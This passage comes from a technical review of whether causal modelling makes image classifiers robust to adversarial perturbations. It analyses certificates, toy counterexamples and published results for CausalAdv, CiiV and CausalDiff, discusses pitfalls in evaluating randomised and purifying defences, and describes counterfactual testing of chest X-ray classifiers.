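Cai and colleagues illustrate the theorem's apparent guarantee with a picture of a car in space. A person sees a car, but a network that relies on the background labels the picture a satellite. A classifier that used only the causes of the label would classify the picture correctly. The guarantee extends to adversarial perturbations only if the attack is an intervention that the theorem covers, the classifier uses the causes of the label, and those causes are readable in the attacked image.

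Whether the theorem covers the attack depends on the graph. It does in the CausalAdv graph, because the label depends only on content C, and nothing the attacker does to E changes P(Y|C). The theorem still applies when PGD computes E from the label, since Rojas-Carulla and colleagues let the other variables depend on Y in any way. The anchor regression theorem is stricter because it requires shifts that are independent of the noise terms. PGD violates this requirement because it computes the perturbation from the image and the label.

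In the graph of Tang and colleagues, where the image itself causes the label, the theorem holds but helps the defender little. The causal function is whatever rule the human annotator applies to the pixels, so following the theorem means labelling each attacked image as the annotator would, and learning that rule is the original problem. One result in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) assumes that interventions produce only values of X that the training distribution covers, but an attacked photograph usually lies outside that range.

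Linear models can extrapolate beyond the training range, but other learners may fail there. Bühlmann adapted anchor regression to random forests, which average many decision trees, and tested it on simulated data with strong shifts. In one simulation the outcome contained a linear term, which a forest cannot extrapolate beyond its training data, and the anchor version had about twice the median error of an ordinary forest. When he fitted a linear model first and used the forest only for the residuals, the anchor version cut the median error by 83%.

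The requirement that the classifier use the causes of the label is harder to meet. In deep CAMA the label causes the image, so no measured variable is a cause of the label. The empty subset is then the only one guaranteed to predict Y in the same way everywhere, and the theorem's best predictor ignores the image and always gives the same answer. That is the right response to an opponent who can make arbitrary changes to how labels produce images. Deep CAMA avoids this result by adding the assumption that the image function stays fixed. In CausalAdv and CausalDiff the cause is the hidden variable C, which generally cannot be identified from labelled images alone.

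Even when researchers can measure every candidate cause, finding the real ones is slow. Invariant causal prediction, a method that Bühlmann reviews, tests every subset of variables for a stable relationship with Y across environments and keeps only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, it selects no false causes. On yeast data with 6,170 genes, 160 unperturbed measurements and 1,479 measurements after single-gene deletions, it found 8 significant links, which would be too few for a good classifier. Of these, 6 proved to be strong effects.

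It is also unclear how much an attacker gains from confounding. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) calculates the gap between least squares and the causal coefficients when one hidden confounder, U, affects every variable. If U affects all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image with strength 1 and the outcome with strength 2, the gap has a Euclidean length of about 2/√3072, or 0.04. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the same direction uses this gap to shift the prediction by about 2ε. At ε = 8/255 the shift is 0.06, while the confounder's own contribution to the outcome has a standard deviation of 2. In this linear case, removing the confounding would hardly affect the attacker. A confounder that affects only a few pixels could matter much more.

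The last requirement fails for images. The theorem applies to a predictor that receives the true value of C, but a classifier receives pixels and must compute an estimate, Ĉ = g(X̃). The perturbation affects this estimate through the path E → X̃ → Ĉ, so an attacker can change the estimate without changing the content. The attack leaves P(Y|C) the same but changes P(Y|Ĉ), and the classifier has access only to Ĉ.

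Rothenhäusler and colleagues include a short calculation that fits this situation better than their main theorem. Suppose the predictor receives each variable with an independent random error of variance at most k. The largest mean squared error of a linear predictor b is then

E[(Y − b·X)²] + k(b₁² + b₂² + …).

The penalty depends on the size of the coefficients, whether or not the variables cause Y. A causal variable that needs a large coefficient becomes a source of error once the predictor's input no longer matches it exactly.

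### A causal classifier that fails at 0.01

An image with two pixels shows how badly the two kinds of robustness can come apart. Content c is +1 or −1 with equal probability and is also the label. Style s is +1 or −1 and agrees with c 95% of the time. The pixels are

x₁ = 0.01c and x₂ = s.

One classifier predicts the sign of x₁, and the other predicts the sign of x₂. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.1.

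| Test condition | Accuracy of sign(x₁) | Accuracy of sign(x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 100% | 95% |
| Style set by a fair coin | 100% | 50% |
| Style reversed | 100% | 5% |
| Ordinary images under attack | 0% | 95% |

The sign of x₁ is a fully causal classifier. It recovers the content perfectly, and no intervention on the style s affects it. But an attacker can flip it in every image with any ε above 0.01. The sign of x₂ relies entirely on a spurious association, yet no attack with ε below 1 changes its predictions.

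The two pixels rank the same way under the formula for random errors. Predicting c exactly from x₁ requires a coefficient of 100, which turns an error variance of k into a squared error of 10,000k. The best prediction from x₂ is 0.9x₂, with a squared error of 0.19 + 0.81k. The causal pixel is the better predictor only when the standard deviation of the errors is below about 0.0044.

No classifier can combine the two strengths. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can set x₁ to zero in every image, leaving x₂ as the only evidence about the content. If a coin flip decides the style, the attacked images of the two classes have the same distribution, and every classifier is right half the time. Knowing the complete causal model does not help, because the attacker has removed the content from the image.

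The content in this example is much fainter than a cat that fills much of a photograph, so a robust classifier may well exist for photographs, but this does not show that a causal classifier would be robust. Suppose instead that content appears twice, with x₁ = c and x₂ = 0.01c, and that a third pixel holds the style. The estimates Ĉ = x₁ and Ĉ = 100x₂ both equal the true content on every natural image and under every intervention on style, but an attacker needs ε above 1 to reverse the first and only above 0.01 to reverse the second. Both estimates fit the same graph and recover the same hidden variable, so a defender has to look at the scale of the pixels to choose between them.

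### Margin and sensitivity

What separates the two estimates is how much Ĉ moves when the pixels move. Let γ be the content margin, meaning that the predicted label stays the same as long as the estimate moves by less than γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the weight in CausalAdv's objective.) An encoder g has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all images x and x′.

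A perturbation E then moves the estimate by at most L‖E‖, so no perturbation smaller than γ/L changes the label. For sign(x₁) in the counterexample, the estimate Ĉ = 100x₁ has margin γ = 1 and L = 100. The certified radius is therefore 0.01, the same size at which the attack starts to work.

The certificate is valid whatever the causal graph, and it does not favor classifiers that rely on causes. The sign of x₂, for example, has margin 1 and L = 1, so its certified radius is 1. A certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change within the certified radius, so a classifier that was wrong about the unperturbed image stays wrong.

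Causal structure can still contribute something that a bound on L does not. Suppose that the encoder estimates the content with an error of at most δ on every natural image, whatever its style:

‖g(f(c, s)) − c‖ ≤ δ for all c and s.

If the rule that turns content into a label tolerates any error smaller than γ, the classifier labels f(c, s) + E correctly for every style s and every perturbation with

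‖E‖ < (γ − δ)/L.

The proof adds the two errors, δ from the encoder and at most L‖E‖ from the attacker. Ignoring style protects against changes of style, a small L protects against changes of pixels, and errors in recovering the content use up part of the margin. With γ = 1 and L = 100, an encoder error of δ = 0.2 reduces the radius from 0.01 to 0.008.

Few networks have an L small enough to be useful without special training. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L for a stack of layers, so ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024. With a margin of 1, that certifies a radius just under 0.001. The true constant can be much smaller, but it is hard to compute for a large network. The objectives of CausalAdv and CausalDiff do not bound it directly, and CausalDiff's encoder has zero accuracy under AutoAttack, as one would expect from an encoder that is too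 sensitive.

The guarantee also depends on the norm that limits the attacker. If the encoder averages n pixels, each ±1 according to the content, an attacker limited to ε per pixel needs ε above 1 to reverse the average's sign, however many pixels there are. An attacker limited by Euclidean length needs a perturbation longer than √n. So spreading the content over more pixels helps against the Euclidean limit but not the per-pixel limit.

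### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote that Wong and Kolter adapted to learned perturbation sets, avoids computing L. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the original certificate, for a vote over copies of the image with noise in the pixels. If the noise has standard deviation τ, the certified radius in Euclidean length is

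τ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the winning label's share of the votes.

The formula again divides a margin by a sensitivity. The margin is Φ⁻¹(p), and averaging over noise limits its Lipschitz constant to 1/τ for any network. In the counterexample, sign(x₁) classifies a share Φ(0.01/τ) of the noisy copies correctly, so its certified radius is 0.01 for every τ. The certified radius of sign(x₂) is 1 on an image whose style agrees with its content.

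Smoothing requires no causal graph, content variable or knowledge of how images arise. The radius it certifies for the spurious classifier is a hundred times that for the causal one, but it gives no guarantee if the style is reversed.

Smoothing is limited in practice by the amount of noise it needs. With 10,000 votes and a permitted error probability of 0.1%, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.2τ, even if every vote agrees. A perturbation that changes each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation τ of at least 0.54 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would obscure most of the picture. Smoothing is therefore much better suited to attacks limited by Euclidean length than to attacks with the usual limit on each pixel.

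### Guarantees when the equations are known

Causal structure does affect the certificate when changing one input changes others. Suppose a lender uses two measurements, in suitable units:

- income: x₁ := N₁
- savings: x₂ := 0.5x₁ + N₂

The lender approves applicants whose score x₁ + x₂ exceeds a threshold, and one applicant exceeds it by 1. An attack shifts the noise terms N₁ and N₂ by d₁ and d₂, where the vector (d₁, d₂) has Euclidean length at most ε. Savings respond to income, so the score changes by 1.5d₁ + d₂, which is at most 1.80ε. The approval is therefore safe up to ε = 0.55. An analyst who ignored the arrow from income to savings would calculate a maximum change of 1.41ε and wrongly certify the approval up to ε = 0.71.

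The same analyst can also underestimate the radius. If the score were 2x₂ − x₁, the effect of income on savings would cancel income's direct effect on the score. The true radius would then be 0.5, but the analyst would calculate 0.45.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2022) uses perturbations of this kind to study the advice that a rejected applicant receives about what to change. It shows that the least demanding advice that would reverse the rejection is not robust to small differences in the applicant's features, which makes sense, since following it takes the applicant only just past the threshold. It also gives methods for finding advice that withstands every perturbation in the set, for linear and differentiable classifiers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models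 and Individual Fairness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024) considers whole distributions instead of single applicants. It replaces the search for the worst case with a penalty on the classifier, and it bounds the error from estimating the SCM from data.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) applies the same idea to a different task. The method learns a map from a detailed SCM to a coarser one, such as from a model of cells to a model of organs, so that intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening. It minimises the error under the worst noise distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one, and the paper proves bounds that help to choose the distance. The proofs rely on strong assumptions, including additive noise, no hidden confounders and a linear map.

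None of this makes a norm-bounded attack on an image easier to resist. Suppose the image is X := f(C, S) + N_X, with separate noise for each pixel. An attack that shifts N_X by at most ε per pixel is the norm-bounded attack, because pixels do not cause one another. The arrows among the latent causes do not affect this attack, just as they did not affect the adversarial distribution. The graph matters when the attacker shifts the noise of a latent cause, such as the lamp in the pendulum pictures of Cai and colleagues. But then the certificate depends on f, which for photographs is a neural network fitted to data, and proofs about known equations do not cover the network's errors.

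Work on learned image features offers some guarantees against interventions on latent causes. Sreekumar and Boddeti use the fact that a hard intervention makes a variable independent of its causes. If a network's features for the variable and its cause still depend on each other in intervened data, the network must be using information about one to predict the other. In their windmill example, this dependence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 after ordinary training and 0.54 when the few intervened points carried equal weight, and the network also lost less accuracy under intervention. Their training method, RepLIn, penalises the dependence. For linear models, they prove that such a penalty lowers the error on intervened data, provided that intervened examples make up a large enough share of the training set. The guarantee covers interventions on the chosen variable, not pixel attacks.

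### Does robustness require a causal model?

The results so far concern what a classifier gains from a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a result in the opposite direction. Their agent makes a decision whose payoff depends on variables in a causal graph, and it knows which intervention has taken place when it chooses. If it chooses optimally under a sufficiently rich set of interventions, its choices are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that affect the payoff. If it chooses almost optimally, they identify an approximate version.

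The proof infers probabilities from the point at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose a variable Y equals 1 with an unknown probability p greater than one half, and the agent wins if it guesses Y. The experimenter announces that he will set Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. An optimal agent guesses 1 as long as (1 − q)p exceeds one half, so if it switches to 0 at q = 0.375, p must be 0.8. Mixing other interventions in the same way gives the remaining probabilities, and the arrows of the causal graph can be worked out from those.

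The theorem does not show that every classifier that resists attacks must contain a causal model. It applies to an agent that has to cope with interventions on all the relevant variables and knows which one has occurred. A deployed classifier receives only pixels and must give the same answer to the same pixels in every environment. Resisting norm-bounded attacks also requires much less than coping with all those interventions. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ resists them at ε = 0.1, although it depends on an association that disappears under an intervention on the style.

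## Measured robustness of the causal defences

No theorem guarantees the accuracy of CausalAdv, CausalDiff or the instrumental methods under attack, so the evidence for them comes from attacking trained networks. Most of these tests use CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, and the accuracies below are for AutoAttack in that setting unless another attack or dataset is named. The team that proposed each defence reported nearly all of its accuracies.

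### Causal terms on top of adversarial training

Zhang, Gong and colleagues compared adversarial training with and without CausalAdv's style term on a WideResNet-34-10, a network several times larger than a ResNet-18. Adding the term raised robust accuracy from 49.58% to 51.56% with plain adversarial training (CausalAdv-M) and from 52.46% to 54.09% with TRADES (CausalAdv-T). It lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points with plain adversarial training and by almost nothing with TRADES.

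Their ResNet-18 experiments, which used PGD with 20 steps, show how the terms of the objective combine.

| Training objective | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% |
| Plain adversarial training with the style term | 80.42% | 54.44% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% |
| TRADES with the style term | 81.22% | 54.55% |

The style term gains 2.5 points over plain adversarial training but only 0.9 over TRADES. The gains from the style term and TRADES overlap almost completely, which suggests that both partly do the same job of regularising the network. If the style term removed a source of error that TRADES leaves alone, one would expect the gains to add up. The style term's weight, λ, also has a narrow useful range. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 in CausalAdv-T lowered accuracy under PGD to 52.07%, below that of TRADES, and clean accuracy to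 74.42%.

The theory behind the style term covers only part of this gain. The bound on the average loss over styles assumes a linear second classifier, and CausalAdv-M reached 53.36% with a linear one. The 54.44% in the table comes from a version that uses a neural network instead, so the proof does not apply to it.

Networks in adversarial training often lose robust accuracy late in training while they continue to improve on the training images, a problem known as robust overfitting. The robust accuracy of plain adversarial training fell from 51.92% at its best point to 46.38% at the end, while that of CausalAdv-M fell from 54.44% to 51.82%. CausalAdv-M therefore reduces robust overfitting, but stopping plain adversarial training at its best point gives about the same robust accuracy as adding the style term and training to the end.

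These comparisons show that the extra term helps a little, but not that it helps because it represents style. A better control would keep the second classifier and feed it a random projection of the network's internal representation. If this control also gained two points, the causal interpretation would not be needed to explain the improvement.

Kim and colleagues tested their causal inoculation more widely, on five adversarial training methods and three networks. It raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in all fifteen cases. It added between 2.0 and 3.9 points to plain adversarial training, with the largest gain on WideResNet-34-10, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 49.5%. It added between 0.6 and 1.3 points to the four stronger methods, which include TRADES. HELP, the best of these on the same network, improved from 50.3% to 51.3%.

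TRADES, which uses neither an instrument nor causal features, gives similar results to causal inoculation:

| Network | Plain adversarial training | Plain training with causal inoculation | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.7% | 42.7% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 46.2% | 46.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 45.6% | 49.5% | 49.0% |

A defender could get most of the gain from the TRADES penalty on inconsistent predictions, without estimating anything causal. The additional gain of about one point over TRADES and the other strong methods is consistent across networks, but the paper has no control that replaces the causal features with another soft target.

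Comparing scores from different papers is much less informative than comparing scores within one paper. Plain adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10 reached 49.58% in the experiments of Zhang, Gong and colleagues and 45.6% in those of Kim and colleagues. TRADES reached 52.46% and 49.0% respectively. The two teams used different learning-rate schedules, which may explain some of the gap between their baselines. That gap is about as large as the largest gain that either team attributes to causality.

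### Random masks with and without the causal penalty

CiiV, the defence that masks images at random, needs no attacked images in training. On a ResNet-18, Tang and colleagues measured 43.23% robust accuracy for CiiV and 43.18% for adversarial training with PGD. CiiV also had higher clean accuracy, 86.89% against 83.94%. Combining the two methods gave 54.21% robust accuracy, 11 points more than adversarial training alone and by far the largest gain for any causal method built on adversarial training.

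The combination adds the masks, the random changes of brightness and the causal penalty together, so the CIFAR-10 figures do not show how much the penalty contributes. Randomised smoothing, which has no causal part, reached 40.10% with ten noisy copies per image, only three percentage points below CiiV.

The CIFAR-100 experiments separate the effect of the penalty from that of the masks. Masked images without the penalty did no better than randomised smoothing, which reached 18.50%, so the masks seem to work about as well as ordinary noise in this test. Adding the penalty raised the result by nearly five points. A penalty ten times as strong added about two more points but reduced clean accuracy from 58.88% to 55.26%.

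Tang and colleagues also ran several sanity checks. In one, they raised ε to 96/255, which should defeat any defence because the attacker can then redraw most of the image, and CiiV's accuracy did fall to zero under PGD. In another, they ran PGD until accuracy stopped falling, after about 100 steps, and adversarial training was more robust than CiiV. After ten steps, CiiV had been more accurate, at 50.75% against 47.19%, so ten steps were too few to test it. They suggest that adversarial training did better in the longer attack because its models had seen attacked images in training.

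The scores under a Euclidean limit of 0.5 also look too good. CiiV's accuracy fell only from 86.89% to 82.48%. In later tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, large networks trained against Euclidean attacks, with extra images from a diffusion model, kept 84.77%. It would be surprising for CiiV's ResNet-18, which was not trained on attacks, to come so close. If CiiV's random brightness changes also operate at test time, they may have made the attack less effective.

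### What each part of CausalDiff contributes

CausalDiff has the highest published score of the causal defences, with 83.01% accuracy under attack and 90.23% on clean images. In the same tests, the best adversarially trained network, trained partly on images generated by a diffusion model, scored 70.90% under attack. The best competing diffusion-based defence, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, scored 75.67%. It purifies the image and then compares how well a diffusion model fits it under each label, without separating content from style.

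Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested versions with parts missing:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.23% | 83.01% |
| Purification followed by an ordinary classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% |
| Search for C and S, without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% |
| Encoder and classifier only | 91.99% | 0.00% |

Purification alone, which involves no causal variables, beats the best adversarially trained network. An earlier method purified images with the same kind of diffusion model, but it sampled from the full range of noise levels and kept only 53.32% accuracy under attack. CausalDiff samples from only the 50 weakest levels, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues credit this change with most of the 21-point improvement.

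Adding the search for C and S to purification gains another 8.4 points. That gain comes from a whole diffusion-based classifier, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating content from style. The single-vector model from the toy study would have been the natural control, but the image experiments do not include it.

The closest test of whether separating C and S helps is an experiment that removes the penalty on dependence between them. Without purification, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 65.04% to 69.14%. CausalDiff's percentages all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512, the sample size mentioned in the appendix, so this difference is 21 images. The standard error of a difference between two independent samples of that size is about 2.9 points. Testing both versions on the same images would reduce the noise, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues also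 report the penalty weight that worked best, which favours the penalty. The evidence that separation helps is therefore weak. The headline figure's lead over purification alone is larger than its sampling error of about 3.3 points either way.

CausalDiff's advantage is smaller on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy under attack was 56.25%, compared with 53.12% for the Robust Diffusion Classifier, but its clean accuracy was 65.62%, compared with 80.47%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class and the older diffusion model they used.

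### Why random and purifying defences are hard to test

PGD and most of AutoAttack follow the gradient of the loss, and a random defence gives a different gradient each time. Suppose the gradient for a pixel averages 0.1 over the defence's random choices, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who computes it once gets the sign right 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws, a method called "expectation over transformation", raises this to 67%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%. Against a linear classifier, one step with these signs would achieve 8%, 35% and 95% of the shift that the true signs produce. Taking many steps reduces the effect of the noise, because errors in different steps partly cancel. Still, a defence can look robust only because the attacker did not average enough.

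Randomness can also make a defence look worse than it is. If a defence mislabels an image on 1% of its random draws, an attack that makes 500 attempts and counts any error as a success has a 99.3% chance of succeeding, even though a deployed system would label that image correctly 99% of the time. A fair test has to fix the attacked image and then classify it many times with new random draws.

Purification causes a second difficulty because it is a long computation built from gradients. An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole pipeline must differentiate through every step. A common shortcut, known as BPDA, replaces the gradient of the purifier with a simple approximation, usually by treating the purified image as if it were the input. Attacks that use this shortcut can be much too weak. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a purification defence called DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy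 against BPDA with 20 averaged draws, which would make it one of the best defences available, but only 53.12% against AutoAttack.

CausalDiff kept 88.48% accuracy against BPDA and 83.01% against AutoAttack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues let the white-box attacks differentiate through purification, the search for C and S, and the final classifier, which is the right way to test such a pipeline. But they mention averaging over random draws only for BPDA. CausalDiff samples random noise in both purification and search, so an AutoAttack run without averaging would have followed noisy gradients.

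The ablation gives a more specific reason for caution, because the search for C and S may mainly hinder the attack instead of correcting the encoder's estimate. The search starts from that estimate, which an attacker can move wherever necessary, and takes ten steps with a step size of 0.00001. With the usual momentum of 0.9, ten steps in a constant direction move a latent number by about 0.0004 times its gradient. Unless the gradients are in the hundreds, the search hardly changes the estimate, yet robust accuracy rises from zero to 69.14%. Gradients that large are possible, since the loss may add up errors over thousands of pixel values.

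A simple way to distinguish the two would be to attack the encoder alone, then give the resulting images to the full search. The search should label most of them correctly if it recovers the content, and almost none if it barely moves the estimate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues do not report this test. AutoAttack's Square Attack gives some protection against this kind of illusion because it needs no gradients, but it keeps a change only if the loss appears to fall, and random outputs make that comparison unreliable too.

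StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks to between 3% and 5%. CausalDiff without purification scored 91.21% on 512 images both before and after the attack. Generative classifiers may tolerate small distortions of shape, or the attack may have failed to find distortions that would change the model's predictions. Increasing the attack's strength until accuracy collapsed, as Tang and colleagues did for CiiV, would help to distinguish these explanations.

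CausalDiff takes five seconds to classify an image, which makes thorough testing difficult. Square Attack queries the classifier up to 5,000 times, so attacking one image could take nearly seven hours on a single graphics card without batching. That probably explains the small sample. Since earlier claims about diffusion defences proved too optimistic under stronger attacks, 83.01% is best treated as an upper bound. The code is public, so other researchers can run attacks with more averaging.

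### Earlier causal defences in a later test

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report scores for earlier causal defences. The table below includes DICE (a causal variant of adversarial training from 2022) and the adversarially trained network mentioned above.

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 per pixel | AutoAttack, Euclidean limit 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
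| CausalAdv-T | 83.71% | 8.76% | 21.95% | 75.60% |
| CausalAdv-M | 70.22% | 24.36% | 49.10% | 48.60% |
| DICE | 82.85% | 37.51% | 41.58% | 82.46% |
| Deep CAMA | 32.19% | 3.38% | 5.53% | 27.54% |

The figures for CausalAdv contradict the original ones. Zhang, Gong and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 54.09% for CausalAdv-T and 51.56% for CausalAdv-M with the same attack and ε. The two CausalAdv-M networks must differ, since the original had 85.24% clean accuracy and this one has 70.22%. The two CausalAdv-T networks have similar clean accuracies, 84.19% and 83.71%, but their robust accuracies differ by 45 points.

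In the later test, the CausalAdv-T network does not behave like an adversarially trained network. It withstands StAdv but collapses under changes to pixel values, whereas the other adversarially trained networks in the comparison do the reverse. CausalAdv trains on PGD images with ε = 8/255, so something may have gone wrong in training or loading the network, although the scores alone are not enough to identify the fault. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say they reproduced one of the purification baselines, but not whether they retrained CausalAdv, used its published code or obtained finished networks. The CausalAdv percentages also do not correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512, so they come from a test on a different number of images.

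Without that information, the later figures are poor evidence that CausalAdv fails and an unsuitable baseline for judging CausalDiff's progress. The original figures have a matching control, because Zhang, Gong and colleagues trained the plain and causal versions in the same way.

Deep CAMA misclassifies two thirds of unmodified photographs when tested on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, which leaves an attack few correct answers to overturn. It is also unclear whether the later test included deep CAMA's fine-tuning step. Its score of 3.38% is therefore weak evidence about the causal graph and largely reflects how poorly small generative models handle photographs. Generative classifiers that do well on clean images can also fail under attack. In the same comparison, one based on a diffusion-type model scored 95.04% on clean images and zero under all three attacks.

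### Testing with counterfactual images

AutoAttack measures resistance to changes in pixels. Causal defences are also meant to make a classifier ignore causes irrelevant to the label, which requires a different test. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* tests this on chest X-rays, where the task is to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the nuisance variables are age and sex.

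A deep SCM generates versions of each patient's X-ray for both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, and the test runs the classifier on all 16 versions. One measure averages the loss over the versions, another takes the worst loss, and a third counts how often the classifier's diagnosis changes. The third does not require the true diagnosis, so hospitals could use it on unlabelled images.

To check whether the measures detect bias, the researchers built three series of increasingly biased classifiers. In one, they added a constant to the score of every female patient. In the other two, they removed training images so that sex or age became associated with the disease. A good measure should get worse at each of the nine steps towards more bias. Averaged over three runs, the ordinary loss got worse at 6.33 steps, the worst-case loss at 7.33 and the average counterfactual loss at 8.66. Concentrating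 on the most harmful version therefore made the test less reliable than averaging over the versions.

Adding 1 to the scores of female patients barely changed the loss on the original X-rays (0.443, against 0.444 for the unbiased classifier) but raised the average counterfactual loss from 0.594 to 0.771. An ordinary test can therefore miss such a bias. Measuring how well the classifier ranks patients within each sex would also miss it, because adding the same number to every woman's score leaves their order unchanged.

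Counterfactual images can also make estimates for small groups more precise. If 100 of 1,000 patients belong to a group, an ordinary estimate of the classifier's average prediction for that group uses 100 images. The counterfactual estimate uses images of all 1,000 patients, redrawn as members of the group. The paper proves that this estimate has lower variance if the generator adds little noise and the SCM is correct. A wrong SCM introduces a bias that does not shrink with more images.

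The generator's errors are the main problem. Even the unbiased classifier had a much higher loss on the counterfactual images (0.594) than on the originals (0.444). When the researchers trained it on one collection of X-rays and tested it on another, its diagnosis changed for 14.3% of the counterfactual images. The classifier may depend on age and sex, but flaws in the counterfactual images may also confuse it, as may have happened with the pendulum pictures. One published value must be wrong, because the worst-case loss for the classifier with the mildest sex bias (1.390) is lower than its average loss over the worst tenth of the versions (1.991).

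The researchers accept that their measures are only as good as the generator's realism and causal validity, and they recommend using them alongside conventional tests on external data.
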